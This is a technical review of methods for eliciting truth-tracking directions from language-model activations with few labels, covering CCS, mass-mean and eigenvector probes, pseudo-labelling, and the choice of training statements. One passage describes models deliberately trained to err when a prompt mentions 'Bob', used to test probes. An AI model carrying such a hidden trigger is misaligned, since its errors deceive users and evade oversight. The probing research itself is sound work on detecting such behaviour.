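At Nora Belrose's suggestion, Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all the datasets, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds.

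Roger concluded that at least 20 directions are good candidates for what the model "believes". Combinations of them often work too. Including or excluding each of the 20 gives 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so Roger argued that finding the right one takes at least 20 bits rather than a few.

These candidates are hard to tell apart because nearly all of them are good. If the wrong ones were at chance, choosing from a million candidates, or about twenty bits, would take only 25 labels by the elimination formula. But two directions with accuracies of 92% and 91% must agree on at least 83% of statements. By McNemar's test, showing that the first is better would take between about 400 and 6,500 random labels, depending on how often they disagree, and choosing it would raise accuracy by one percentage point.

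Burns mainly replied that the 20 directions may be functionally equivalent. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different planes can separate them. Burns cared about whether the directions sort statements differently, and the experiment doesn't show that they do.

A commenter on the post gave an example that supports this. Suppose every number in an activation is the same quantity X plus a little independent noise. Any single number is then an almost perfect measure of X, and the directions that read off different numbers are all perpendicular. Twenty such directions would give nearly identical results, so a designer could use any of them. Roger accepted that real datasets have this kind of redundancy.

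Roger reports how accurate the 20 directions are but not how often their classifications differ, which determines how many labels are needed to choose among them. If they rarely differ, the 20 bits describe a choice that hardly affects classification. The choice could still matter on new kinds of statements, which directions that agreed on reviews and news topics might classify differently. It could also matter for steering, because adding one direction to an activation changes it differently from adding a perpendicular one.

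The unsupervised loss is not a reliable substitute for labels when choosing a direction. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every statement has a CCS loss of 0.2, and Roger found that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on test statements. They often gave both statements in a pair a high probability, or both a low one. Their classifications were still mostly correct, because CCS averages the two outputs and the correct one was usually closer to 0 or 1. A low loss is therefore neither necessary nor, as the France example showed, sufficient for an accurate probe.

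### Removing the difference between the averages

In another experiment, Roger used labels to compute the plain mass-mean direction, removed each activation's component along it, and trained new probes on what was left. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%, whereas removing the CCS direction had lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

Roger inferred that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth, and that CCS doesn't find it. Burns took the result as a hopeful sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature.

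Several commenters pointed out that the result may be mostly linear algebra. Removing the difference between the class averages gives any linear score the same average for true and false statements. If the two classes are also spread the same way around their averages, no linear probe can beat chance. One commenter simulated data in which two separate dimensions each predicted the class and found the same collapse, so the experiment can't show whether a model has one truth feature or several. Roger agreed that the effect isn't specific to neural networks, but noted that it isn't guaranteed, because outliers can pull the averages away from the bulk of the data.

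Burns also suggested a way to use the mass-mean direction without labelling every statement, which is to split the statements into two groups using the CCS verdicts and subtract one group's average from the other's. In the spherical Gaussian example, with centres 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1, a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the truth direction is 84% accurate. With plenty of unlabelled statements, the difference between the averages of its two groups has a cosine of 0.97 and is 97% accurate. A few labels would then be needed only to show which end of the new direction means true. But if the first direction mainly tracks something else, such as sentiment, the new one will probably track that property even better.

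### Ranked candidates from an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that CCS can depend heavily on its random starting point. They trained it from 30 starting points on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On simple statements about cities, the starting point hardly mattered. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90%. Roger had found that different seeds gave similar directions, but tested this only on datasets where CCS was accurate.

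They also removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the consistency term alone gave average accuracies of 60% to 70%, and the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, which helps when truth is the most prominent difference between the two versions and hurts otherwise.

Their alternative has an exact solution. After centring the activations, find the unit vector w that maximises

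−Σ (w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activations in a pair and the sum runs over all pairs. Each term is positive when the two scores have opposite signs. The best w is an eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, so computing it requires no random starting point. The other eigenvectors are further candidates, all perpendicular to one another and ranked by their eigenvalues. Where CCS was stable, the first eigenvector was about as accurate as CCS. Elsewhere, it usually fell between the best and worst CCS runs.

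The eigenvalues also help show how many candidates to consider. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ in one main respect. The eigenvalues were closer in size on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

On COPA, a dataset of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The first eigenvector tracked sentiment. For example, given "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated the outcome in which the guests went hungry from the one in which they were gracious. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. This fits Burns's view that truth is on a short list of candidate directions.

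Schouten and Bloem also measured the accuracy of the first five principal components of the pair differences. In these examples, truth was not the first component:

| Dataset and token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, full stop | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 50% |
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 55% |
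| COPA, answer | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% | 50% |

Selection with labels should work very well for cities. If the components make independent errors, ten random labels are enough to pick and orient the second component in about 97% of draws, which raises the probe's accuracy from 51% to 97%. Selection is much harder for COPA, where McNemar's test would need about 145 labels to distinguish the 71% component from the 60% one, again assuming independent errors.

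A better unsupervised method can make selection unnecessary. At the full stop, the first eigenvector reached 99% on cities and 93% on both Amazon reviews and comparisons. Computing the eigenvectors takes no labels and little time, so it is worth doing before using labels to choose among principal components.

### When truth is not the most prominent difference

Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on datasets where other properties compete with truth. LIAR is a collection of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance, and the prompt specified which of the two to judge. In Civil Comments, readers' comments on news have several properties, such as toxicity and sexual explicitness, and the prompt named one of them.

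*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that most methods found the most prominent property, regardless of which property the prompt named. This was political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, some unsupervised methods learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues used the test labels to choose each direction's orientation, so these failures come from the directions themselves.

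They also tried weighted combinations of several candidates, either random directions or principal components. Combining principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but not the competing property on Civil Comments. This suggests that lower-ranked components can contain useful information about truth, but that unsupervised weighting doesn't reliably recover it.

A few labels can reveal that a direction tracks the wrong property, although this takes more labels than orienting a good direction. A direction that follows political stance in LIAR is at chance on truth, but it will still match at least four of five labels in one orientation or the other 38% of the time. A stricter test accepts a direction only if it matches at least 12 of 15 labels in one orientation. A chance-level direction passes this test about 4% of the time, and a 90% accurate one passes 94% of the time.

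A longer list of candidates needs a stricter test, since each extra candidate could pass by luck. With 20 candidates, a reasonable rule is to use 25 labels and require 21 matches. The probability that any chance-level candidate passes is then below 2%, and a candidate that is 90% accurate passes 90% of the time. If none passes, the labels can be used to train a supervised probe instead.

These figures assume that the competing property is unrelated to truth. If political stance matched truth 80% of the time, a direction that tracked stance would have a 65% chance of matching at least 12 of 15 labels. Ruling out that direction would require labels on statements where stance and truth conflict.

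## Combining many unlabelled statements with a few labels

If the few labels are used only to choose among candidate directions, the result can't be better than the best candidate. The alternative is to fit the direction to labelled and unlabelled statements together. The five main methods for doing this each depend on an assumption about how truth relates to other variation in the activations.

### What a label is worth once the clusters are known

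Castelli and Cover worked out the ideal case in the 1990s. Suppose unlabelled data form two clusters, one for each class, and we already know the exact distribution of each cluster. We don't know which cluster is which class, or what share of the data each one contains. With u unlabelled and n labelled examples, and far more unlabelled than labelled, the error above the best achievable is then roughly

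O(1/u) + e^(−Kn)

For classes of equal size, K = −ln ∫√(p₁(x)p₂(x))dx, where p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of the two classes. K is larger when the classes overlap less. For two spherical Gaussians with standard deviation s and centres a distance D apart, K equals D²/(8s²), which is 2 when D = 4 and s = 1. Each label then cuts the second term by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so three or four labels are plenty.

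This result assumes that one cluster contains the true statements and the other contains the false ones. If political statements instead cluster by party, a few labels will show which party's statements are true slightly more often, but the classifier will still be useless for separating true statements from false ones.

The result also assumes that the distributions are known. Ratsaby and Venkatesh proved a related theorem for Gaussian clouds whose centres have to be estimated. In that case, the number of unlabelled examples that guarantees a given error grows roughly as the cube of the dimension. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, studied the case where the assumed shape of the clusters is only approximately right. The error still falls exponentially with the first few labels, until it is about as large as the mismatch between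 the assumed clusters and the data. After that it falls as 1/√n, and more unlabelled examples don't help.

### Fitting a probe inside the leading components

The simplest combination uses unlabelled contrast pairs to choose a small subspace and labels to find a direction within it:

1. Centre the "Yes" and "No" activations separately and subtract one from the other in each pair.
2. Compute the top r principal components of these differences.
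3. Describe each labelled pair by its r coordinates, and reverse their signs if the "No" version is the true one.
4. Average the results. This average is a mass-mean direction with r numbers instead of 4,096.

Unlike an ordinary mass-mean probe, the method works even if "Yes" is the right answer in every labelled pair, because of the sign reversal in step 3.

The Gaussian label curve gives an idea of the benefit. D and s now describe the two clouds of differences. Suppose D = 4, s = 1 and there are 10 labels. The probe is then 58% accurate in all 4,096 dimensions. The table shows its accuracy inside the subspace, depending on how much of the squared length of the truth difference lies there.

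| Components kept | All of the truth difference | Half of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 84% |
| 100 | 86% | 72% |

With ten labels, a probe on five components that contain half of the truth difference is more accurate than one on a hundred components that contain all of it, so it is better to keep too few components than too many. But more labels can't restore the missing half, so the five-component probe can never exceed 92% accuracy. In this example, a probe that uses all 4,096 dimensions catches up with it at about 1,000 labels.

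In real data, the leading components have unequal variances, and the first is often something other than truth. In the examples from Schouten and Bloem, truth was mostly in the second or fourth component. A mass-mean probe in that subspace would pick up noise from the higher-variance components, so it needs some correction for variance.

### Taking the covariance from unlabelled statements

The corrected mass-mean direction, V⁻¹θ, needs the within-class covariance V, which a few labels aren't enough to estimate. One option is to replace V with the covariance T of all the unlabelled activations, which can be computed without knowing which statements are true.

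In principle this gives the same direction. Let δ be the exact difference between the class averages. If half the statements are true,

T = V + ¼δδᵀ

The Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for inverting a matrix after adding a product of two vectors, then gives

T⁻¹δ = V⁻¹δ / (1 + ¼δᵀV⁻¹δ)

The divisor is a single number, so T⁻¹δ and V⁻¹δ differ only in length. In the earlier two-number example, where another property moves activations along the diagonal, V⁻¹δ is (25.2, −24.8) and T⁻¹δ is (1.85, −1.82). If the share of true statements is π rather than one half, π(1 − π) replaces ¼, and the two vectors still differ only in length.

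But this substitution only works for the exact difference δ, and a few labels give a noisy estimate θ. Multiplying θ by T⁻¹ shrinks the part that points towards truth by a factor equal to the divisor, but doesn't shrink most of the noise. In the spherical example with D = 4 and s = 1, the divisor is 5. With 10 labels in 50 dimensions, accuracy falls from 91% to 64%, and reaching 90% takes 25 times as many labels, more than 200 instead of 9. The total covariance is therefore a good substitute when there are enough labels to estimate δ well, but with ten it can be worse than no correction.

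Contrast pairs can avoid this problem. Each pair contains a true and a false version of a statement, so averaging the two activations should cancel most of the effect of truth. The covariance of these averages still includes variation in topic and wording, which makes it a better estimate of V, but it misses any property that differs between the two versions, such as sentiment.

Estimating the covariance also requires a lot of unlabelled text. Even with 8,192 statements (twice the number of dimensions) and δ known exactly, errors in the estimated inverse covariance would lower accuracy in the spherical example from 97.7% to about 92%. Computing the covariance inside a subspace of 20 or 50 components, or adding a constant to its diagonal, largely avoids this problem.

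Using the leading principal components keeps the directions with high variance, while multiplying by an inverse covariance gives those directions less weight. Which method helps depends on whether truth is one of the main ways the unlabelled statements differ.

### Adding labels to an unsupervised loss

A third option is to train one probe on both kinds of data, by minimising

(average CCS loss over unlabelled pairs) + λ × (average logistic loss over labelled statements)

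With a small λ, the labels mainly orient the direction. With a large λ, the result is close to a logistic probe.

A small weight λ on the labelled loss is enough to set the probe's orientation. If the probe outputs 0.95 and 0.05 for the two versions of a statement, swapping these outputs leaves the CCS loss unchanged. But if the first version is labelled true, the swap raises its logistic loss from 0.05 to 3.0, so even λ = 0.01 gives the right orientation a clearly lower total loss. However, an optimiser that starts near the wrong solution may stay there, so it is safer to start it from the mass-mean direction of the labelled statements.

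*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (Scoville, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar method, Glia, which trains a probe briefly on labelled examples and then continues with an unsupervised loss adapted from CCS. The probes are small neural networks rather than linear probes, and the tasks are sentiment and legal classification. In the legal tasks, the labels come from six worked examples in the prompt.

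The table compares F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) on two legal datasets. The task in CUAD is to determine whether contracts contain particular clauses, and the task in Learned Hands is to identify the legal issues in a post. The "Six labels only" probe was trained on the worked examples without the unsupervised loss.

| Model and dataset | Six labels only | Glia, oriented by the six labels | Glia, oriented by test labels |
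| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, CUAD | 80.2 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Learned Hands | 67.2 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, CUAD | 59.3 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Learned Hands | 52.3 | 51.2 | 78.3 |

For Mistral-7B, the unlabelled data added 13 to 21 points. In the last row, the method found useful classifiers, but six labels often weren't enough to determine which of a classifier's two outputs meant "true". The label count also makes Glia look slightly better than it is, because Scoville and colleagues tuned its settings and used between 32 and 1,024 rounds of initial training, depending on the model.

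VINC-S, a method from the research group EleutherAI, adds labels to an eigenvector problem like the one Schouten and Bloem solved. It looks for the unit vector w that maximises

wᵀ(αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄)w

The first three matrices need no labels. They reward high variance between statements, similar scores for paraphrases, and opposite scores within contrast pairs. A₄ is proportional to θθᵀ, where θ is the mass-mean direction from labelled statements, so using A₄ alone gives the mass-mean probe. The objective has the same value for w and −w, so the method also uses labels to choose between them.

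EleutherAI tested the combined method on models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" but not when it mentions "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions in prompts mentioning Alice and tested them on harder questions in prompts mentioning Bob. Averaged over tasks and layers, the best combinations had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the mass-mean probe and 0.611 for a version without the supervised term. Supervision helped no more than the variance term, and EleutherAI described the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful. The experiment didn't vary the number of labels, so combining labelled and unlabelled statements might still help more when there are too few labels for a good mass-mean probe.

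### Weighting many candidates

Another method adds up the scores of many candidate directions instead of picking one, and gives more weight to those that do well on labelled statements. Canavan and colleagues did this with 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading principal components. They computed each direction's AUROC on labelled data, subtracted 0.5, divided by 0.1 and took the exponential to get its weight, then scaled the weights to add up to 1. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance and 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.8.

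These weights rise so steeply with AUROC that, with a small labelled set, they would depend mostly on luck. With five true and five false statements, a useless direction has about a 1.6% chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.92 or more, so about four in 256 useless directions would do so and get nearly as much weight as a good one. The standard error of a useless direction's AUROC is 0.19 with ten labels and 0.06 with 100. With ten labels, it makes sense to use far fewer candidates and weights that rise less steeply.

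The formula also gives almost no weight to directions that are accurate but reversed. For example, flipping the sign of a direction with an AUROC of 0.1 would raise its AUROC to 0.9. Flipping these directions before weighting them would fix this, but it would also make high scores that arise by chance twice as common.

### When the labels come from an easier task

Canavan and colleagues tested both the combined loss and the weighted ensembles, but their labels came from a different task. They wanted to know how to get accurate answers to questions that people can't judge, so they assumed that labels exist only for a much easier task. The labelled examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the unlabelled examples came from the harder target task.

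On GSM8K, the school maths problems, the model had to judge which of two solutions was correct. Adding to the prompt that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. The professor's opinion is probably a more prominent feature of the activations, so methods that look for prominent features are more likely to find it.

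The labelled number comparisons didn't reliably keep probes from following political leaning on LIAR or toxicity on Civil Comments. Adding the supervised term to CCS solved neither problem. Some ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning, including both ensembles weighted using the number comparisons and ensembles weighted only by agreement between candidates, so the labels may not explain their success. On Civil Comments, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, only a prompting method that reuses the model's own earlier answers as examples avoided following toxicity.

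Adding unlabelled data appears to have made probes worse in one experiment, which tested whether they could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. In the training sets, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama-3.1-70B. No other method exceeded 0.75, including those that combined the same labels with unlabelled commands. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the number comparisons alone gave 0.67. Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as the length of the answer.

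On the mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, a good probe would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, which have no correct answer. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but all the unsupervised and combined methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

These results are discouraging for labels from an easier task, but they are much weaker evidence about a few labels from the target task. A few labelled political statements can usually show whether a probe follows political leaning, while number comparisons can't because they contain none. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on the target task only to set an upper bound on performance, using the full training set, and didn't test ten or twenty target labels.

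### Spreading labels to unlabelled statements

The fifth method uses a first probe to label more data. A designer trains a probe on the labelled statements, runs it on the unlabelled ones, treats its most confident predictions as pseudo-labels, and trains again on the labelled and pseudo-labelled statements.

A mass-mean probe trained on a few labels can be retrained on its own verdicts about unlabelled statements. Burns suggested a similar refinement for CCS verdicts, which are produced without labels. In the ideal Gaussian case, retraining works even when the first probe is very weak, such as one that is 58% accurate with 10 labels in 4,096 dimensions. With unlimited unlabelled statements and all the probe's verdicts used as pseudo-labels, retraining once raises accuracy to 81%, and retraining again raises it to 97%, almost the maximum. The first probe's errors point in random directions,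 so they mostly average out over many statements, while the weak signal from truth doesn't.

Suppose a second property, unrelated to truth, also splits the statements into two groups, twice as far apart as the true and false ones. With a typical draw of ten labels, the first probe picks up a little of this property by chance. Retraining once amplifies it more than truth, and accuracy drops to about 51%. For roughly Gaussian data, each round is equivalent to multiplying the probe's direction by the covariance matrix, which pulls it towards the first principal component. Pseudo-labelling therefore has the same weakness as unsupervised methods, and the original labels prevent this drift only if they keep a substantial weight in later rounds.

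Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, report the best evidence that pseudo-labels can help with truth. Their method, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, detects false answers that a model has generated. It isn't a probe of ordinary activations, because it adds a trained vector to the activations at an early or middle layer, which changes everything the model computes afterwards. It works in four steps:

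1. Train the vector on 32 or 64 labelled answers so that the final activations of true and false answers gather around two separate points.
2. Assign pseudo-labels to unlabelled answers, keeping the proportion of true ones the same as in the labelled set.
3. Keep the 128 pseudo-labels on which the classifier is most confident.
4. Train again on both sets.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions. Training used 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 64 for each of the other three.

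| Dataset | CCS | Few labels only | With pseudo-labels | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.664 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.601 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.771 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 0.626 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Pseudo-labels raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, to within about 0.03 of the result from training on every label. The fully labelled set has only about 510 answers for TruthfulQA, but about 7,400 for TriviaQA. Park and colleagues also varied the number of labelled answers from 8 to 64. With 32 or 64, the AUROC was close to that of the fully labelled version, but 8 were clearly too few.

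Besides the 32 labels, Park and colleagues used 100 labelled questions per dataset to choose the layer, and they tuned the other settings on the 100 from TruthfulQA. The total is 132 labels for TruthfulQA and at least 164 for each of the other datasets. The labels came from an automatic comparison with reference answers. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.751.

Without the trained vector, the same procedure scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the vector seems to be essential. This doesn't show that a mass-mean probe would fail on 32 labels, because the procedure's two central points start at random and each training step moves them only 1% of the way towards the class averages. With 32 examples there is one step per pass through the data, so after the 20 passes of the first stage the random starting points still have a weight of about 80%. A fair comparison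 would use the class averages themselves.

The benefit of pseudo-labels depends on their accuracy. Of the 128 selected, 95% were correct on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA. When Park and colleagues deliberately made 25% of the TruthfulQA pseudo-labels wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.813, barely above the 0.809 without pseudo-labels. Using a labelled set in which half the answers were true, a different proportion from the unlabelled set, also lowered the AUROC, from 0.842 to 0.828 on TruthfulQA and from 0.858 to 0.825 on SciQ. Researchers who deliberately balance their labels should therefore estimate the share of true statements in the unlabelled pool separately.

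### Labels that predict one another

Pseudo-labelling can also start with no labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning a language model can predict each label from the others. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels for maths, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of answers.

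Fabien Roger tried the same idea with linear probes. Mutual predictability here means choosing the consistent labelling with the lowest cross-validation error, so that a probe trained on some of the examples best predicts the labels assigned to the rest. With Llama-2-13B activations and 100 unlabelled training examples from standard truth datasets, this did about as well as a supervised probe on most of the datasets. Roger used the test labels only to choose which of the two labels meant "true", and a few labels could have been enough for that.

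Roger later became more doubtful that the method works because of mutual predictability. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Roger, found that Roger's probe did about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods look for a direction that separates the data into two groups with a wide gap between them. A labelling with a wide gap is easy to predict from a subset and also gives the confident outputs that CCS rewards. If the widest gap is between political parties, both methods would find that instead of truth.

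Shrivastava and colleagues also tested simpler ways of generating labels, which don't search for mutual predictability. On maths problems and the helpfulness of answers, fine-tuning a model on its own predictions, corrected for logical consistency, worked almost as well as fine-tuning it on a small set of correct labels. But with the full training sets, which were over ten times larger, correct labels improved results by about 10 points, while the simpler methods mostly gained less, stayed level or collapsed.

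They also had trouble reproducing the original search. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. An unsupervised procedure gives no indication of when to stop. Twenty human labels would usually reveal such a collapse. A labelling that is 75% accurate matches at least 13 of them about 90% of the time, while one that is 46% accurate does so about 7% of the time.

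## Choosing which statements to label

The choice of statements to label can matter more than their number. A probe may track a property other than truth, and labels can reveal this only if that property and truth differ on some of the labelled statements. If they never differ, every label fits both, and a thousand labels distinguish them no better than ten.

### Two properties that always agree

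One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets consists of statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, without multiples of ten. These 45 numbers give 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible statements, and the dataset contains all of them. Even labelling every statement would not show whether a probe had learned "this statement is true" or "the first number is larger", because the two properties agree on all 1,980. Statements with "smaller than" would distinguish them, because there the two properties always disagree.

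City statements have the same problem with the association between city and country:

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The number of negated statements a probe needs depends on how it is trained. Suppose truth moves activations by 1 in one direction (forwards for true statements, backwards for false ones) and association moves them by 2 in a perpendicular direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both. The table gives the accuracy on negated statements of a mass-mean probe with enough labels to make its averages exact.

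| Share of labels on negated statements | Plain mass-mean | Corrected mass-mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 85% |
| 25% | 8% | 95% |
| 40% | 64% | 97% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

With only plain statements, both probes mostly follow association, so they get nearly every negated statement wrong. A few negated statements are enough for the corrected probe to recover, because association then varies within each class. The uncorrected probe needs almost equal numbers of plain and negated statements, so that association averages out. A designer with twenty labels in 4,096 dimensions can't estimate the correction well, so the safe choice is ten plain and ten negated statements, which in this example would be more useful than a thousand plain ones.

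A linear probe can't classify the four Paris statements as true or false from association and negation alone, because a statement is true when it has exactly one of these properties, and no straight boundary separates those statements from the others. If a linear probe classifies all four correctly, the model must already have combined the two properties.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the probe has found truth. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, cite evidence that models represent such "exactly one" combinations even for arbitrary pairs of features. So a probe might learn to detect whether a statement either links associated words or contains "not", but not both. It would then wrongly label "It is false that Paris is in France" as true. Reversing statements in several ways guards against this.

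### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark tested whether adding opposite statements to the training data helps a probe transfer to other datasets. They trained probes on city statements, with and without their negations, and on "larger than" statements, with and without "smaller than" ones. They then tested each probe on datasets with other topics and sentence structures, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The negated city statements add no new geography, so any benefit from them has to come from breaking the correlation between truth and other features of the statements.

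Adding opposite statements improved transfer, though accuracy was still lower on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. Mass-mean probes transferred about as well as logistic and CCS probes, so the choice of statements seems to have mattered more than the probing method.

Adding opposite statements also strengthened the directions' effect on the model's answers, as the steering results for LLaMA-2 showed. In an early version of that experiment, on the original LLaMA-13B, adding negations raised the logistic direction's effect from 0.52 to 0.66 when making the model treat false statements as true, and from 0.24 to 0.58 when making it treat true ones as false. The mass-mean direction's effect rose from 0.72 to 0.95 and from 1.28 to 1.41, respectively.

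Negated statements also help keep a probe from learning how probable the text is instead of whether it is true. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. In a training set with equal numbers of plain and negated statements, probability therefore does little to predict truth.

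Some models need opposite statements in the probe's training data more than others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe could pass while doing only slightly better than chance.

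The importance of including negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, with one that reverses under negation. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A designer who doesn't know how a new model behaves can include negations with little extra work, since negating a labelled statement reverses its label.

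### Ten examples from each of forty datasets

Including opposite statements helps stop a probe from learning features other than truth, provided the designer has thought of those features. Training on many kinds of statement may also guard against some that nobody has thought of. The best-known evidence is from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, from sentiment analysis to arithmetic. They trained probes on up to 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on 8 datasets from the other three tasks, which were short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

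A probe trained on a single dataset can do poorly on others. On LLaMA2-7b-chat, a logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets. A mass-mean probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on those eight datasets.

Training on many datasets gave much better transfer. In the table, "cross-task" means the training data included no dataset from the test task. "In-domain" means it included every dataset, with examples from the test dataset.

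| Method | Cross-task accuracy | In-domain accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Logistic probe | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% | 85.2% |

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, while the number of examples per dataset mattered far less. With 41 datasets, training on 10 examples from each (410 labels) worked about as well as training on 800 from each (32,800 labels). However, the researchers also used 100 validation examples from each training dataset to choose which attention heads to read, which adds 4,100 labels, and tuned two further settings on other labelled examples. The experiment is good evidence that a few examples per dataset can be enough to fit a probe, but the whole procedure needed thousands of labels.

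The logistic probe may do better in-domain partly because it learns a feature other than truth. More than half of its 10-point gain over the cross-task setting comes from the two summary datasets. On one of them, XSum, its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 90.2%. The correct XSum summaries came from the original dataset, while GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so a probe trained on XSum examples could identify false summaries by GPT-4's style.

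A small extension of the Gaussian model shows why extra examples from the same datasets help so little. Suppose the difference between true and false activations in each topic is a shared truth vector of length D plus a vector of length g that is specific to the topic. If the topic-specific vectors point in unrelated directions, a mass-mean probe trained on n labels spread evenly over m topics has a cosine with the shared direction of roughly

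cos² ≈ D²/(D² + g²/m + 4ds²/n)

Adding labels shrinks the last term, but g²/m shrinks only with more topics. The table uses D = 4, g = 12, s = 1 and an effective dimension of 50.

| Topics | Cosine with 400 labels | Cosine with 32,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, 400 labels from forty topics are far better than 32,000 labels from ten. The formula assumes that the topic-specific parts cancel. If every topic shares the same rival feature, averaging over any number of topics won't remove it.

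### What later studies confirmed and contradicted

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the case for diversity within a single dataset. It trained separate probes, each with more than two classes, on city locations, medical indications and word definitions. The probe trained on word definitions transferred best, which the paper attributes to the definitions' wide range of topics. The probe trained on city locations reached an average correlation of 0.62 with the correct classes on medical statements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

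Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the strongest contrary result in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven question sets, including general knowledge, biology and maths, and trained probes on six to predict correctness on the seventh. On all seven sets, these probes did substantially worse than probes trained on the target set. Even the best combination of the six other probes' directions, chosen using labels from the target set, did worse than an ordinary probe trained on that set.

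This result conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues less than it seems to. Six tasks are far fewer than 41 datasets, and by the formula above, training on six topics would still leave a large topic-specific part. The labels also differ, since Azizian and colleagues recorded whether the model's own generated answer was correct. When they trained one probe on all seven sets, it performed nearly as well as the seven specialised probes. One linear probe could therefore work for every task if it had labels from each.

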